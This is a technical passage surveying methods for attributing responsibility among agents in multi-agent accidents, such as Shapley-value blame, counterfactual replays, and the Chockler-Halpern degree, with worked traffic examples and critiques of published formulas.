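The table shows how much each coalition could have reduced the risk, but not how to divide that reduction between its members. Near the crossing, the car alone could have reduced the risk by 0.6 and the lorry alone by 0.3. Together they could have reduced it by 0.8, which is less than the sum of their separate reductions, 0.9.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is a standard way of dividing a joint result. If the agents join the coalition one at a time, each agent's contribution is the change it makes on joining, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. If the car joins first, it reduces the risk from 1 to 0.4, a contribution of 0.6. If it joins after the lorry, it reduces the risk from 0.7 to 0.2, a contribution of 0.5. Its average is therefore 0.55. The lorry contributes 0.3 if it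 joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its average is 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.8, which is the total reduction in risk from 1 to 0.2.

The speeding at the first step adds 0.2 to the car's total, whichever order we use, and nothing to the lorry's. Over both steps the car has 0.75 and the lorry 0.25. In general, writing N for the set of all agents, agent i's total is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_{Y\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w(Y)\,\big[\,Q(s_t,a_t^{Y})-Q(s_t,a_t^{Y\cup\{i\}})\,\big],\qquad w(Y)=\frac{|Y|!\,(n-|Y|-1)!}{n!}.$$

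The weight w(Y) is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of Y come before agent i. The last step is to divide each total by the sum of all of them:

$$\mathrm{DoR}_i=\frac{\varphi_i}{\sum_{j}\varphi_j}.$$

Here the sum is already 1, so the degrees of responsibility are 0.75 and 0.25.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has four properties at once. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates this theorem, which is due to Shapley. An agent that never changes the outcome gets nothing. Two interchangeable agents get the same value. The individual values add up to the total, which game theorists call *efficiency*. If two games are added together, each agent's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games. Because of this last property, linearity, dividing the risk at each step and adding up the shares gives the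 same result as adding up the risks first and dividing once.

The formula above uses the standard weight, which also appears in Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The weight that Niu and colleagues print is different. It equals the standard weight multiplied by (|Y| + 1)/n, so it gives too little importance to joining early. This looks like a slip in a binomial coefficient. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) writes the standard weight as

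$$w(Y)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|Y|}},$$

while the printed one amounts to the same expression with $\binom{n}{|Y|+1}$ in place of $\binom{n-1}{|Y|}$.

With the printed weight, the totals no longer add up to the whole reduction in risk. The final division hides this error but only partly corrects it, so the car's share in the example would be 0.76 instead of 0.75. The error is larger if one agent could have prevented an accident alone and two others only together. The first agent's share is then 0.60 instead of 0.67. Interchangeable agents still get equal shares, and agents that make no difference still get nothing, because the printed weight depends only on the size of the coalition.

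### When every outcome is certain

Much of this method is unnecessary if the model is deterministic. From any state, either some sequence of joint actions avoids the unsafe set or none does, so V* is always 0 or 1. If the accident was avoidable at the start of the record, V* starts at 0 and ends at 1. It cannot return to 0 once the accident is unavoidable, so it changes from 0 to 1 at exactly one step, called the *decisive step*.

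Only the decisive step affects how responsibility is divided. Before it, the observed actions lead to a state from which the team can still avoid the accident, so the replayed risk is 0 and nobody can reduce it. After it, the risk is 1 whatever anyone does. At the decisive step, the risk is 1 if nobody changes their action and 0 if everybody acts safely. If only a coalition of agents acts safely, it either averts the accident or does not. An agent's share of responsibility is the fraction of all orders in which agents could join the coalition, one at a time, where its joining averts the accident. Political scientists use the same quantity to measure the voting power of parties in a parliament.

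| Who could have averted the accident at the decisive step | Shares |
|---|---|
| only A | A 1, B 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| only A and B together | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| A alone, or B and C together | A 0.67, B 0.17, C 0.17 |

This argument requires that acting safely never makes matters worse. The condition holds if each coalition chooses the safest response to what the others really did. It can fail if each member instead performs its own part of a single joint plan. Suppose two cars, A and B, meet head-on in a narrow lane. They would pass safely if both steered to their own right or both to their own left, but A steered left, B steered right, and they collided. Either driver could have avoided the collision by steering the other way, so with safest responses the shares are 0.5 each. With a joint plan, the shares depend on an arbitrary choice between two equally safe plans.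 If the investigator's software chooses "both steer right", B has already done its part, so A gets all the responsibility. If the software chooses "both steer left", B gets it all.

The second and third rows of the table have the same shares, although they describe very different accidents. In the second row, whichever driver joins the coalition first averts the accident, and in the third, whichever joins last does. Each driver joins first in half of the orders and last in the other half. The difference between the rows may not matter to an insurer who only has to divide a bill, but it should matter to an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash, because improving one vehicle is enough in the second row, while both must be improved in the third.

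Any other rule that is efficient and treats interchangeable agents equally would have the same problem as the Shapley value. In both cases the total is 1 and the two drivers are interchangeable, so each must get half. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where four agents repeatedly chose between two levels of a graph. The team was rewarded at a step only if at least m agents chose the lower level, and the agents being judged always chose the upper one. The total Shapley blame was the same for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Blaming each agent only for what it could have changed alone did distinguish the cases, but not usefully, because the agents' blame added up to more than the actual loss when m was 1 and to zero when m was 2.

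An older measure distinguishes the two accidents because it does not divide a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the intuition that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's choice becomes decisive. In a 6–5 vote, every voter on the winning side is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would first have to switch sides, so each has a degree of 1/6. If either driver alone could have averted the crash, each has a degree of 1. If both had to act, one driver would first have to change before the other's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/2. Because these degrees do not add up to a fixed total, they can't be used directly to split a bill.

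### Three simulated crashes

Niu and colleagues tested their method on three safety violations taken from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which they modelled in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. For the calculation, they divided the road into cells and gave the vehicles four possible actions. In any given state, each joint action always leads to the same next state, so the derivation above applies to all three violations.

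In the first crash, one agent's degree of responsibility was 1 and the other's was 0. In the second, which involved three agents, the degrees were 0.5, 0 and 0.5. In the third, they were again 1 and 0.

If transitions are deterministic, the first result means that only one of the two agents could have averted the crash at the decisive step. The second result means that the third agent could not have helped, but the other two would each get half whether either could have averted the crash alone or both had to act. The replays show which was the case, so this would be easy to report alongside the shares.

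The third result was largely settled before the calculation. The model gave the truck in that crash no alternative action, so switching it to "safe" behaviour could not change anything and its share had to be 0. The other vehicle's share then had to be 1, unless the crash was unavoidable. This may be a sensible way to model that crash, but it means that whoever lists the available actions decides how responsibility is divided.

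The three cases show that the calculation works on small examples and produces numbers that are easy to read. Niu and colleagues did not compare the shares with the verdicts of crash investigators, so the cases are no evidence that the numbers agree with expert judgement. The cases also involve no probabilities between 0 and 1, so they do not test situations where the sum over steps would matter, such as the speeding car whose early mistake and later failure to brake both count.

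### Larger numbers of agents

The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of vehicles, n. The number of joint states grows exponentially with n, and the joint Q-function needs an entry for every joint action in each state. The method also has to consider 2ⁿ coalitions at every step. Niu and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this computation.

The first is a filter that leaves out any agent whose observed action was already "marginally safe", so the method forms coalitions only from the others. With ten agents of whom seven pass the test, this reduces the number of coalitions from 1,024 to 8. Leaving out an agent whose observed action is the same as its safe action changes nothing, because swapping the two has no effect in any coalition.

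A filter that examines one agent at a time can fail to identify who was responsible for an accident that only joint action could have prevented. Suppose A and B both had to act safely to avoid an accident, but neither did. With B's action held fixed, nothing A could have done would have reduced the risk, so A would pass a test that compares A's available actions. B would pass the same test, leaving nobody to share the responsibility. A filter used to save time therefore has to allow for such accidents.

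The second way uses the fact that distant agents often have little effect on each other. A car braking two streets away hardly changes the risk at this crossing. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, describe the agents as nodes in a network, with links between those that affect each other directly. Each agent i has its own Q-function, which predicts its own future rewards. The *exponential decay property* holds if changing the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away alters agent i's Q-function by at most

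$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where c is a constant. If it holds, one can replace the full table with a *local Q-function* that includes only the agents within κ links and has an error no larger than this bound. The method then needs to consider only coalitions of nearby agents, so the amount of work depends on the size of a neighbourhood and no longer on the number of vehicles in the city. The property remains a standard tool, and *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) uses it to let agents learn from their neighbours alone.

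The error in a degree of responsibility is harder to bound. Each term in the formula for φ is a difference between two Q-values, so its error can be twice as large as the error in one of them. The Shapley weights add up to 1, so averaging over coalitions adds nothing further. But φ sums over T steps, which gives

$$\big|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i\big|\le 2\,T\,c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},$$

where φ̂ is the value calculated from the local Q-functions. The theorem that Niu and colleagues state appears to omit the factor T. If c = 1, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 5, the bound is 0.03 for a single step but 0.31 for ten steps, which is too loose to be of much use.

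The theorem also bounds only the error in φ, not the error in the final share. When the totals are small, a small error in them can change the shares completely. For example, if two drivers each have a true total of 0.01, each has a share of 0.5. An error of 0.01 in each total could change the totals to 0.02 and 0, and the shares to 1 and 0.

It is unclear whether the property holds for road traffic. Qu and colleagues prove it for agents that interact weakly enough. They measure an interaction by the largest change that one agent can cause in the probabilities of another agent's next state, and they include the effect of an agent's own state and action on its own next state. For each agent, these effects must sum to less than 1. If transitions are deterministic and a vehicle has any control over where it goes, its effect on itself is already 1. The condition therefore fails in a model like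 the one used for the three CARLA crashes, even without counting the effects of other vehicles. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the property may still hold there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Qu and colleagues note that decay is automatic if later rewards are discounted, because an effect that takes many steps to arrive counts for less. But a discounted Q-function no longer gives the probability of a violation, so discounting would change what the shares measure. Qu and colleagues also assume in their definition that each agent reacts only to its own state. However, a joint safest policy may require one vehicle to react to another that is far away, and information can then cross the network in a single step.

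### When nobody could have done better

The single vehicle from the earlier sections is at the Edge with two steps left. The driver holds the wheel steady, which is the safest action, and crashes anyway. No other behaviour would have reduced the risk, so φ is 0 for everyone involved and the degree of responsibility is 0/0, which is undefined.

One could add a rule that nobody is responsible in such a case. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) needs no extra rule, because it holds an agent responsible only if the agent had a strategy that guaranteed avoiding the outcome, whatever the others did. In its example, a car and a lorry collide whenever the car driver brakes, regardless of what the lorry driver does, so the lorry driver is not responsible. This definition handles the vehicle at the Edge without dividing by zero, but it is much stricter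 in other cases about who counts as responsible. In the crash at the crossing, the lorry driver could have reduced the risk from 1 to 0.7 by braking, but would bear no responsibility because braking could not guarantee avoiding the crash.

The result can also be undefined because the recording starts too late. If it starts one step after the crash became unavoidable, every replay has a risk of 1 and the method has nothing to divide. The investigator may then conclude that nobody was at fault, when the fault occurred before the recording began.

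### What the division by the total hides

Dividing by the total removes all information about how avoidable the accident was. If the only thing anyone could have done was reduce the risk from 1 to 0.99, the driver who failed to do it has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as a driver who could easily have prevented the crash.

The totals before division are more informative. We can split the certainty that the accident happened into three parts:

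$$1=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first term is the risk at the start that even perfect cooperation could not have removed. The middle sum is the risk that the agents added by acting less safely than they could have. With the standard weights, it equals the sum of all the φ values. The final sum is luck, the changes in risk from chance events after the agents chose.

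Suppose the driver on the Road, who could have parked with no risk at all, goes fast instead. The vehicle drifts to the Edge, the driver correctly brakes, and the vehicle crashes. With an unlimited horizon, going fast raised the least achievable risk from 0 to 0.02. Drifting to the Edge raised it to 0.20 and the failed braking raised it to 1, and both of these were bad luck. The driver's choice therefore accounts for 0.02 of the total and luck for 0.98, yet the degree of responsibility is 1. (Treating luck as something outside the driver's choices raises its own problems, because the same hidden events might also have affected the safer course of action.)

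Triantafyllou and colleagues leave out the final division, so the agents' blame adds up to the amount by which the team fell short of its best possible performance. This total is zero if nobody could have done better and small if the loss was hardly avoidable. Anyone who needs percentages can still calculate them, and could report the total next to them.

They also prove that no rule can be efficient, treat interchangeable agents equally, assign no blame to agents that make no difference, and ensure that an agent never gets more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result. The Shapley value lacks the last property. Suppose the car accelerates near the crossing instead of carrying on. The probability of a crash falls from 1 to 0.95 if the lorry does not brake, but rises from 0.7 to 0.9 if it does. The car's total for this step rises from 0.55 to 0.625, although accelerating made the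 actual crash less likely.

This may not be a fault, since accelerating took away most of the lorry driver's chance to prevent the crash. But it means that a vehicle trained to minimise its own share of responsibility might not choose the action that makes a crash least likely.

### Early recklessness

The car's speeding counted only because two drivers who both brake near the crossing still crash with probability 0.2. If braking had been certain to work, the risk after speeding would have been 0 in the replay, and the speeding would have added nothing to the car's total. In every model with certain outcomes, an action before the decisive step likewise has no effect on the shares, however dangerous it was.

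The method calculates the risk added by each action on the assumption that everyone behaves perfectly from the next step on. Suppose the car speeds towards the crossing and then brakes, but a tired lorry driver fails to brake. Speeding adds 0.2 to the car's total, and the failure to brake adds 0.2 to the lorry's by raising the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, so each has a 0.5 share of the responsibility. If both drivers braking had been certain to prevent the crash, the lorry driver would bear all of it. Yet tired drivers are common, and speeding is dangerous partly because others may not react in time. The method leaves out this part of the danger because it assumes that they will.

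*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also divides responsibility with the Shapley value, but reverses the roles, so that the members of a coalition keep their actual strategies and everyone else may do anything. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) is closer to the method described here, which it cites, but changes both the assumption about the future and the final division. It trains automated vehicles to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. At each step, a model generates possible futures for each action a vehicle could have taken. The *tail risk* is the average cost in the worst of these futures, and a vehicle's responsibility is how much its actual action raised this risk above the level expected from a safer reference policy.

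The model learns these futures from recorded traffic, so a vehicle that cuts in is judged by how the surrounding traffic tends to respond rather than by the best possible response. Teng and colleagues average the excess risk over the steps of an episode, so an early action can count even if a perfect response could still have prevented a crash. Because they do not divide this average by the total for all vehicles, every vehicle's responsibility can be low at once. They also count the added risk to each affected vehicle separately, so making one vehicle safer does not cancel out endangering another.

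Their reference policy shifts probability towards lower-risk actions but stays close to what the vehicle already does, so it is not the safest policy. The designer chooses a coefficient that determines how close it stays. A very cautious designer and a lenient one would therefore assign different amounts of responsibility for the same driving.

Teng and colleagues use these numbers to decide how strongly training should correct each vehicle. When they corrected all vehicles equally instead, the rate of successful merges in dense traffic fell from 31% to 13%, and the average speed fell from 22 to 14 metres per second. The crash rate rose from 4.7% to 6.7%, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs. So using the numbers helped the vehicles learn the task, mostly by not slowing down those that were causing little danger. The experiment did not test whether the numbers are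 a fair basis for blame after a crash.

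## How much does the division depend on what the other agents are assumed to do?

In Niu and colleagues' replay, the agents outside the coalition repeat their recorded actions for one step, then all agents cooperate to avoid an accident. Other researchers assume the agents outside the coalition keep their usual policies or act as opponents. This assumption can change who bears most of the responsibility, even for the same accident and model.

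### Four assumptions

Suppose the members of a coalition Y choose the policy σ_Y that minimises the probability of a violation. How low they can make this probability depends on the other agents, written −Y. In the formulas below, ā stands for recorded actions, π for known policies, and τ for the first step in the unsafe set.

The numbers are for the car near the slippery crossing from the previous section. The lorry driver did not brake there, but suppose this driver brakes half of the time in such situations. The lorry could also swerve towards the car, which would cause a crash with probability 0.9 if the car brakes and probability 1 if the car carries on.

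| The other agents | Lowest risk for coalition Y | Car carries on | Car brakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat their actions | $\min_{\sigma_Y} P^{\sigma_Y,\bar a_{-Y}}(\tau\le T)$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| keep their policies | $\min_{\sigma_Y} P^{\sigma_Y,\pi_{-Y}}(\tau\le T)$ | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| cooperate | $\min_{\sigma_Y}\min_{\sigma_{-Y}} P^{\sigma_Y,\sigma_{-Y}}(\tau\le T)$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
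| are adversaries | $\min_{\sigma_Y}\max_{\sigma_{-Y}} P^{\sigma_Y,\sigma_{-Y}}(\tau\le T)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If we assume the lorry driver repeats the recorded action, the car driver could have removed 0.6 of the risk by braking. If we assume the lorry driver is determined to hit the car, braking would have removed only 0.1.

The cooperative formula cannot divide responsibility by itself, because if everybody minimises the risk, every coalition gets the same value, the least achievable risk. Somebody's behaviour therefore has to stay fixed. Niu and colleagues fix the outsiders' actions for one step. Another option is to fix the coalition's own strategy and let the outsiders minimise the risk, as in the icy-junction example below.

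*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) compares helpful and hostile behaviour in models without chance. It starts from a recorded run that ends in failure and divides responsibility among the states of the system. States on the run repeat their recorded choices unless they belong to the coalition. The choices of states off the run are not fixed, and they are assumed to favour avoiding the failure in the "optimistic" version and causing it in the "pessimistic" one.

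For safety requirements, Baier and colleagues list a polynomial-time algorithm for the optimistic shares. Computing the pessimistic shares is #P-complete, so there is probably no fast general algorithm for it. But the optimistic shares are coarser, because every actor gets either zero or the same constant, according to *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024). The optimistic version assumes that everyone helps after a deviation from the run, so one good deviation is enough, and all the actors who could have made one are interchangeable. The pessimistic version can produce graded shares, such as 2/3 for one actor and 1/6 for each of two others.

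### When the others react

Holding the other agents' actions fixed can produce strange verdicts if those agents could see what the first agent did and respond to it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote into either the water or the wine, and an assassin who sees this and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

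If we hold the assassin's action fixed, the bodyguard could have saved the victim by choosing the wine, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. If we instead hold fixed the assassin's policy of poisoning whichever drink has no antidote, the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

Assuming that agents always keep their policies can give the wrong answer. In another example from the same paper, the assassin has two chances to poison the water and takes the second only if the water is still clean. Suppose the assassin poisons it at the first chance. If we undo that action and let the policy run, the assassin poisons the water at the second chance and the victim still dies. The first poisoning then makes no difference by itself, although it plainly killed the victim.

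Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that handles both cases. An action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the replay as in reality. If the information differs, the action is treated as a background condition, which the replay may change without counting it as a cause. This rule clears the bodyguard in the first story and makes the first poisoning the cause in the second. They also tested existing definitions on the card game Goofspiel. When they corrected for this problem and a related one, the total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

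Under Niu and colleagues' replay, the assassin bears full responsibility in both stories. They assume that the assassin cooperates after the bodyguard's choice, so the bodyguard can safely put the antidote in either drink. In the previous section, assuming future cooperation hid the danger of speeding, but here it spares the bodyguard blame for being outmanoeuvred by the assassin.

One can also measure how much of an effect comes through other agents' reactions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. In one failed case, they estimate that a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with probability 82%. About 46% of this effect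 came from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition.

The paper suggests that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might not have foreseen its reactions. Excluding the part of the effect that came through those reactions would reduce the clinician's blame to 73.5%. One way to separate the two agents' effects is to let one agent react while the other repeats its recorded actions. But across 8,728 alternative actions, the separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The paper therefore uses the Shapley value to divide the joint effect between the agents.

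### Two safest policies that collide

Cooperation is ambiguous when more than one joint policy is safest. The two cars that met head-on in the narrow lane had two such policies, since both could steer left or both could steer right. Driver A followed the "left" policy and driver B the "right" one, so they ended up on the same side of the lane and collided.

Each driver followed a different safest joint policy. If each chooses a policy by tossing a coin, they collide half of the time, although the lowest achievable risk is zero. A single agent does not have this problem over a finite horizon. If two policies are each safest from every state, the agent can switch between them at any moment without adding risk, because every action that either policy recommends attains the minimum in the backward recursion. With several agents, the minimum is taken over joint actions, so combining one agent's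 action from one safest policy with another agent's action from a different one can raise the risk.

Each driver's share was 0.5 when the other was assumed to respond as safely as possible, but the shares can differ when we account for how people usually drive. Suppose 90% of drivers on this road steer right. Against an ordinary driver, steering left leads to a collision with probability 0.9 and steering right with probability 0.1. By this measure A, who steered left, added 0.8 to the risk, and B added nothing. A's choice is dangerous because of the convention, which a calculation that assumes a perfectly cooperative partner leaves out.

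### The icy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, fixes the behaviour of the coalition instead of the outsiders. The members of a coalition J keep their actual strategies π_J, and everyone else does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely within k steps:

$$v(J)=\min_{\sigma_{-J}}P^{\pi_J,\sigma_{-J}}(\tau\le k).$$

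This is the risk that J's behaviour creates even if all the other agents do their best to compensate. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value in this game, which is the average increase in risk when the agent joins those who keep their actual strategies.

In Mu and Najib's main example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. Braking would fail to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The cars collide unless at least one stops.

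| Cars that brake | Cars that carry on | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Since "carry on" is what both cars actually did, the middle column gives the coalition J. Car 1 raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. The two degrees are therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,\qquad \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24.$$

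Car 1 gets the larger degree because its brakes are better, so its decision not to use them mattered more. If car 2 had perfect brakes, the degrees would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

The degrees 0.64 and 0.24 add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the *attributable value*. It is the probability of the outcome under the actual strategies minus the lowest probability that all the agents could achieve together, here 1 − 0.12. They illustrate it with a vehicle that is certain to be late if it turns left and late with probability 0.2 if it turns right. Its responsibility for turning left is at most 0.8, because a 0.2 risk of lateness was unavoidable.

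Mu and Najib prove that the degrees add up to the attributable value and have the Shapley value's other fairness properties. An agent's degree can fall when we widen the outcome, for example from "a crash at the next step" to "a crash within two steps", although they state that it cannot. Suppose two agents each press a button. Each has a degree of 0.5 for the outcome "both press", but agent 1 has a degree of 0 for the wider outcome "agent 2 presses". The proof correctly shows that every coalition's risk is at least as high for the wider outcome, but the Shapley value depends on differences between these risks, which can shrink.

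Another of their propositions is that an agent's degree for "A or B" is at most the sum of its degrees for A and for B. This fails even with one agent. For example, a driver might have a choice of two roads. On the first, exactly one mishap happens, either a delay or a puncture, each with probability 0.5. On the second, both happen with probability 0.5 and otherwise neither does. A driver who takes the first road has a degree of 0 for each mishap, since each is equally likely on both roads. But the risk of at least one mishap is 1 on the first road and 0.5 on the second, so the degree for "delay or puncture" is 0.5.

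Computing a degree of responsibility takes limited memory but may take a long time. Once a coalition's strategies are fixed, the remaining agents face an ordinary MDP, and a program can find the lowest risk in polynomial time. The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the program can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Mu and Najib prove the same for checking statements in a logic that combines probabilities, rewards and degrees of responsibility. They do not prove that either problem is among the hardest in PSPACE.

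Mu and Najib also consider agents who know the rule in advance. *Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) had already looked for Nash equilibria that balance reward against responsibility. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. At the icy junction, Mu and Najib subtract ten times each car's degree from its payoff and report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625.

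Those figures come from formulas that give both cars a degree of zero when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24 above. If the cars brake with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the definition gives

$$(1-x_1)(0.64-0.16x_2)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-x_2)(0.24-0.16x_1).$$

Under these formulas, with the example's payoffs added up, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. Car 2 gains two units by not braking, and its degree of responsibility is only 0.08 because car 1 is already braking. Car 2 would have a reason to brake only if the weight on responsibility exceeded 24.

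### Why two opposite replays agree

Niu and colleagues' method also gives 0.64 and 0.24 at the icy junction. In their replay the coalition consists of the cars that brake, so we read the same table by its left column. Car 1 lowers the risk from 1 to 0.2 if it joins first and from 0.6 to 0.12 if it joins second, an average of 0.64. Car 2's average is 0.24. Dividing each average by their total, 0.88, gives degrees of responsibility of about 0.73 and 0.27.

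The agreement holds for any accident with a single step. Let r(Y) be the risk when the members of Y act as safely as possible and the others repeat their actions. The agents who keep their actual behaviour are then exactly those outside Y, so with N for the set of all agents,

$$r(Y)=v(N\setminus Y).$$

Suppose agent i joins Y in Niu and colleagues' game, and let J be the remaining agents. Risk falls by r(Y) − r(Y ∪ {i}), which equals v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J), the rise in risk when i joins J in Mu and Najib's game. The Shapley value gives these two events the same weight, because reversing an order of joining in which the agents before i are Y gives one in which they are J. Game theorists call such a pair of games *dual*. This argument depends on the standard Shapley weights. With the weights Niu and colleagues print, which favour joining late, the final shares would be 0.76 and 0.24.

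The methods differ over several steps. Niu and colleagues start a new replay from each recorded state and change one step at a time. Mu and Najib start only once, from the beginning, and let agents outside the coalition change all of their actions. The table applies both methods to the car and the lorry from the previous section, assuming that each driver's recorded actions were also that driver's strategy. Each entry gives the car's share of the total, then the lorry's.

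| What happened | Step by step | Whole strategies |
|---|---|---|
| The car speeds and neither brakes | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.85 and 0.15 |
| The car speeds and brakes, the lorry does not brake | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| The same, if both braking would have been certain to prevent the crash | 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In the first row, if only the car keeps its strategy, the lorry can brake and reduce the risk to 0.7. If only the lorry keeps its strategy, the car does not speed and the risk is 0. The car's degree is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 1 = 0.85, and the lorry's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. The lorry's share is smaller than in the step-by-step replay because its failure to brake is harmless unless the car speeds. When a replay starts near the crossing, the car has already sped, so the lorry's failure to brake counts in full.

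The last row shows that changing whole strategies fixes a weakness of the step-by-step method, which does not count early recklessness if perfect behaviour could still have prevented the crash. But the investigator must then know what each agent would have done in situations that never arose. Niu and colleagues avoid this requirement by using only the recorded actions.

### Blame for lost performance

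The 2021 work of Triantafyllou and colleagues divides lost *return*, meaning the expected total reward, instead of added risk. Later rewards count for less. The return can include lost time as well as crashes, so a driver who parks for no reason also causes a loss. If J(π) is the return under the agents' actual policies, the amount that a coalition S could have recovered alone is

$$\Delta_S=\max_{\sigma_S}J(\sigma_S,\pi_{-S})-J(\pi).$$

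The agents outside S keep their known policies throughout. Mu and Najib assume cooperative outsiders, but this leads to the same division if the return is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, without discounting and over the same horizon. In both cases, one group keeps its policies and the rest do as well as possible. The methods differ only in which group is called the coalition. By the duality argument, the Shapley values agree over any number of steps, so the last column of the table above applies to both methods.

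Triantafyllou and colleagues ask what properties a good rule for blame should have. *Validity* means that the total blame never exceeds the total loss, a weaker requirement than efficiency. *Rationality* limits each group's blame to the loss that group could have recovered by itself. *Contribution monotonicity* means that an agent's blame depends only on the differences it makes to coalitions, and never falls when those differences grow. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule that satisfies contribution monotonicity and treats interchangeable agents equally.

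They compare it with four other rules:

- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have recovered alone.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages an agent's contributions with equal weight on every coalition.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without breaking the rationality limits.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, splits each coalition's recoverable loss equally among the members who can make a difference to some coalition, and then averages over all non-empty coalitions.

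Applied to the icy junction, with a crash as the only loss, the rules give the following blame:

| Rule | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Marginal contribution assigns more blame than the actual loss because it double-counts the crashes that either car could have prevented alone (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). Max-efficient rationality fixes only the total blame, so someone has to choose among many ways to divide it. The Banzhaf index always equals the Shapley value for two agents but can assign too much blame when there are more. In the four-agent experiment from the previous section, when at least two agents had to change their behaviour, the Banzhaf index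 assigned more blame than the actual loss, while max-efficient rationality assigned none.

Average participation leaves part of the total blame unassigned in exchange for better incentives. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in a grid world where one agent steers and another can override it but is penalised for doing so. They varied how accurately the second agent modelled the first when planning. Under average participation and marginal contribution, the second agent got the least blame when its model was correct. This was not true under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, so an agent could reduce its blame by acting on an inaccurate model of its partner.

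To apply any of these rules, an investigator needs the agents' policies and usually has to estimate them. In the experiments, Shapley values based on a single best estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose *Blackstone consistency*, named after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The property requires that an agent never get more blame than it would if all the agents' policies were known. One way to ensure this is to calculate the agent's blame for every plausible set of policies and use the lowest value.

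Suppose the car never brakes near the slippery crossing, and records show only that the lorry driver brakes between 0% and 40% of the time. The Shapley value is between 0.53 and 0.55 for the car and between 0.15 and 0.25 for the lorry. The cautious rule assigns the lower values, 0.53 and 0.15. The lorry driver benefits most from the missing evidence because it concerns the lorry driver's own habits. As uncertainty grows, the cautious rules assign less, and in the experiments marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality soon fell to zero.

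### Separate labels and other baselines

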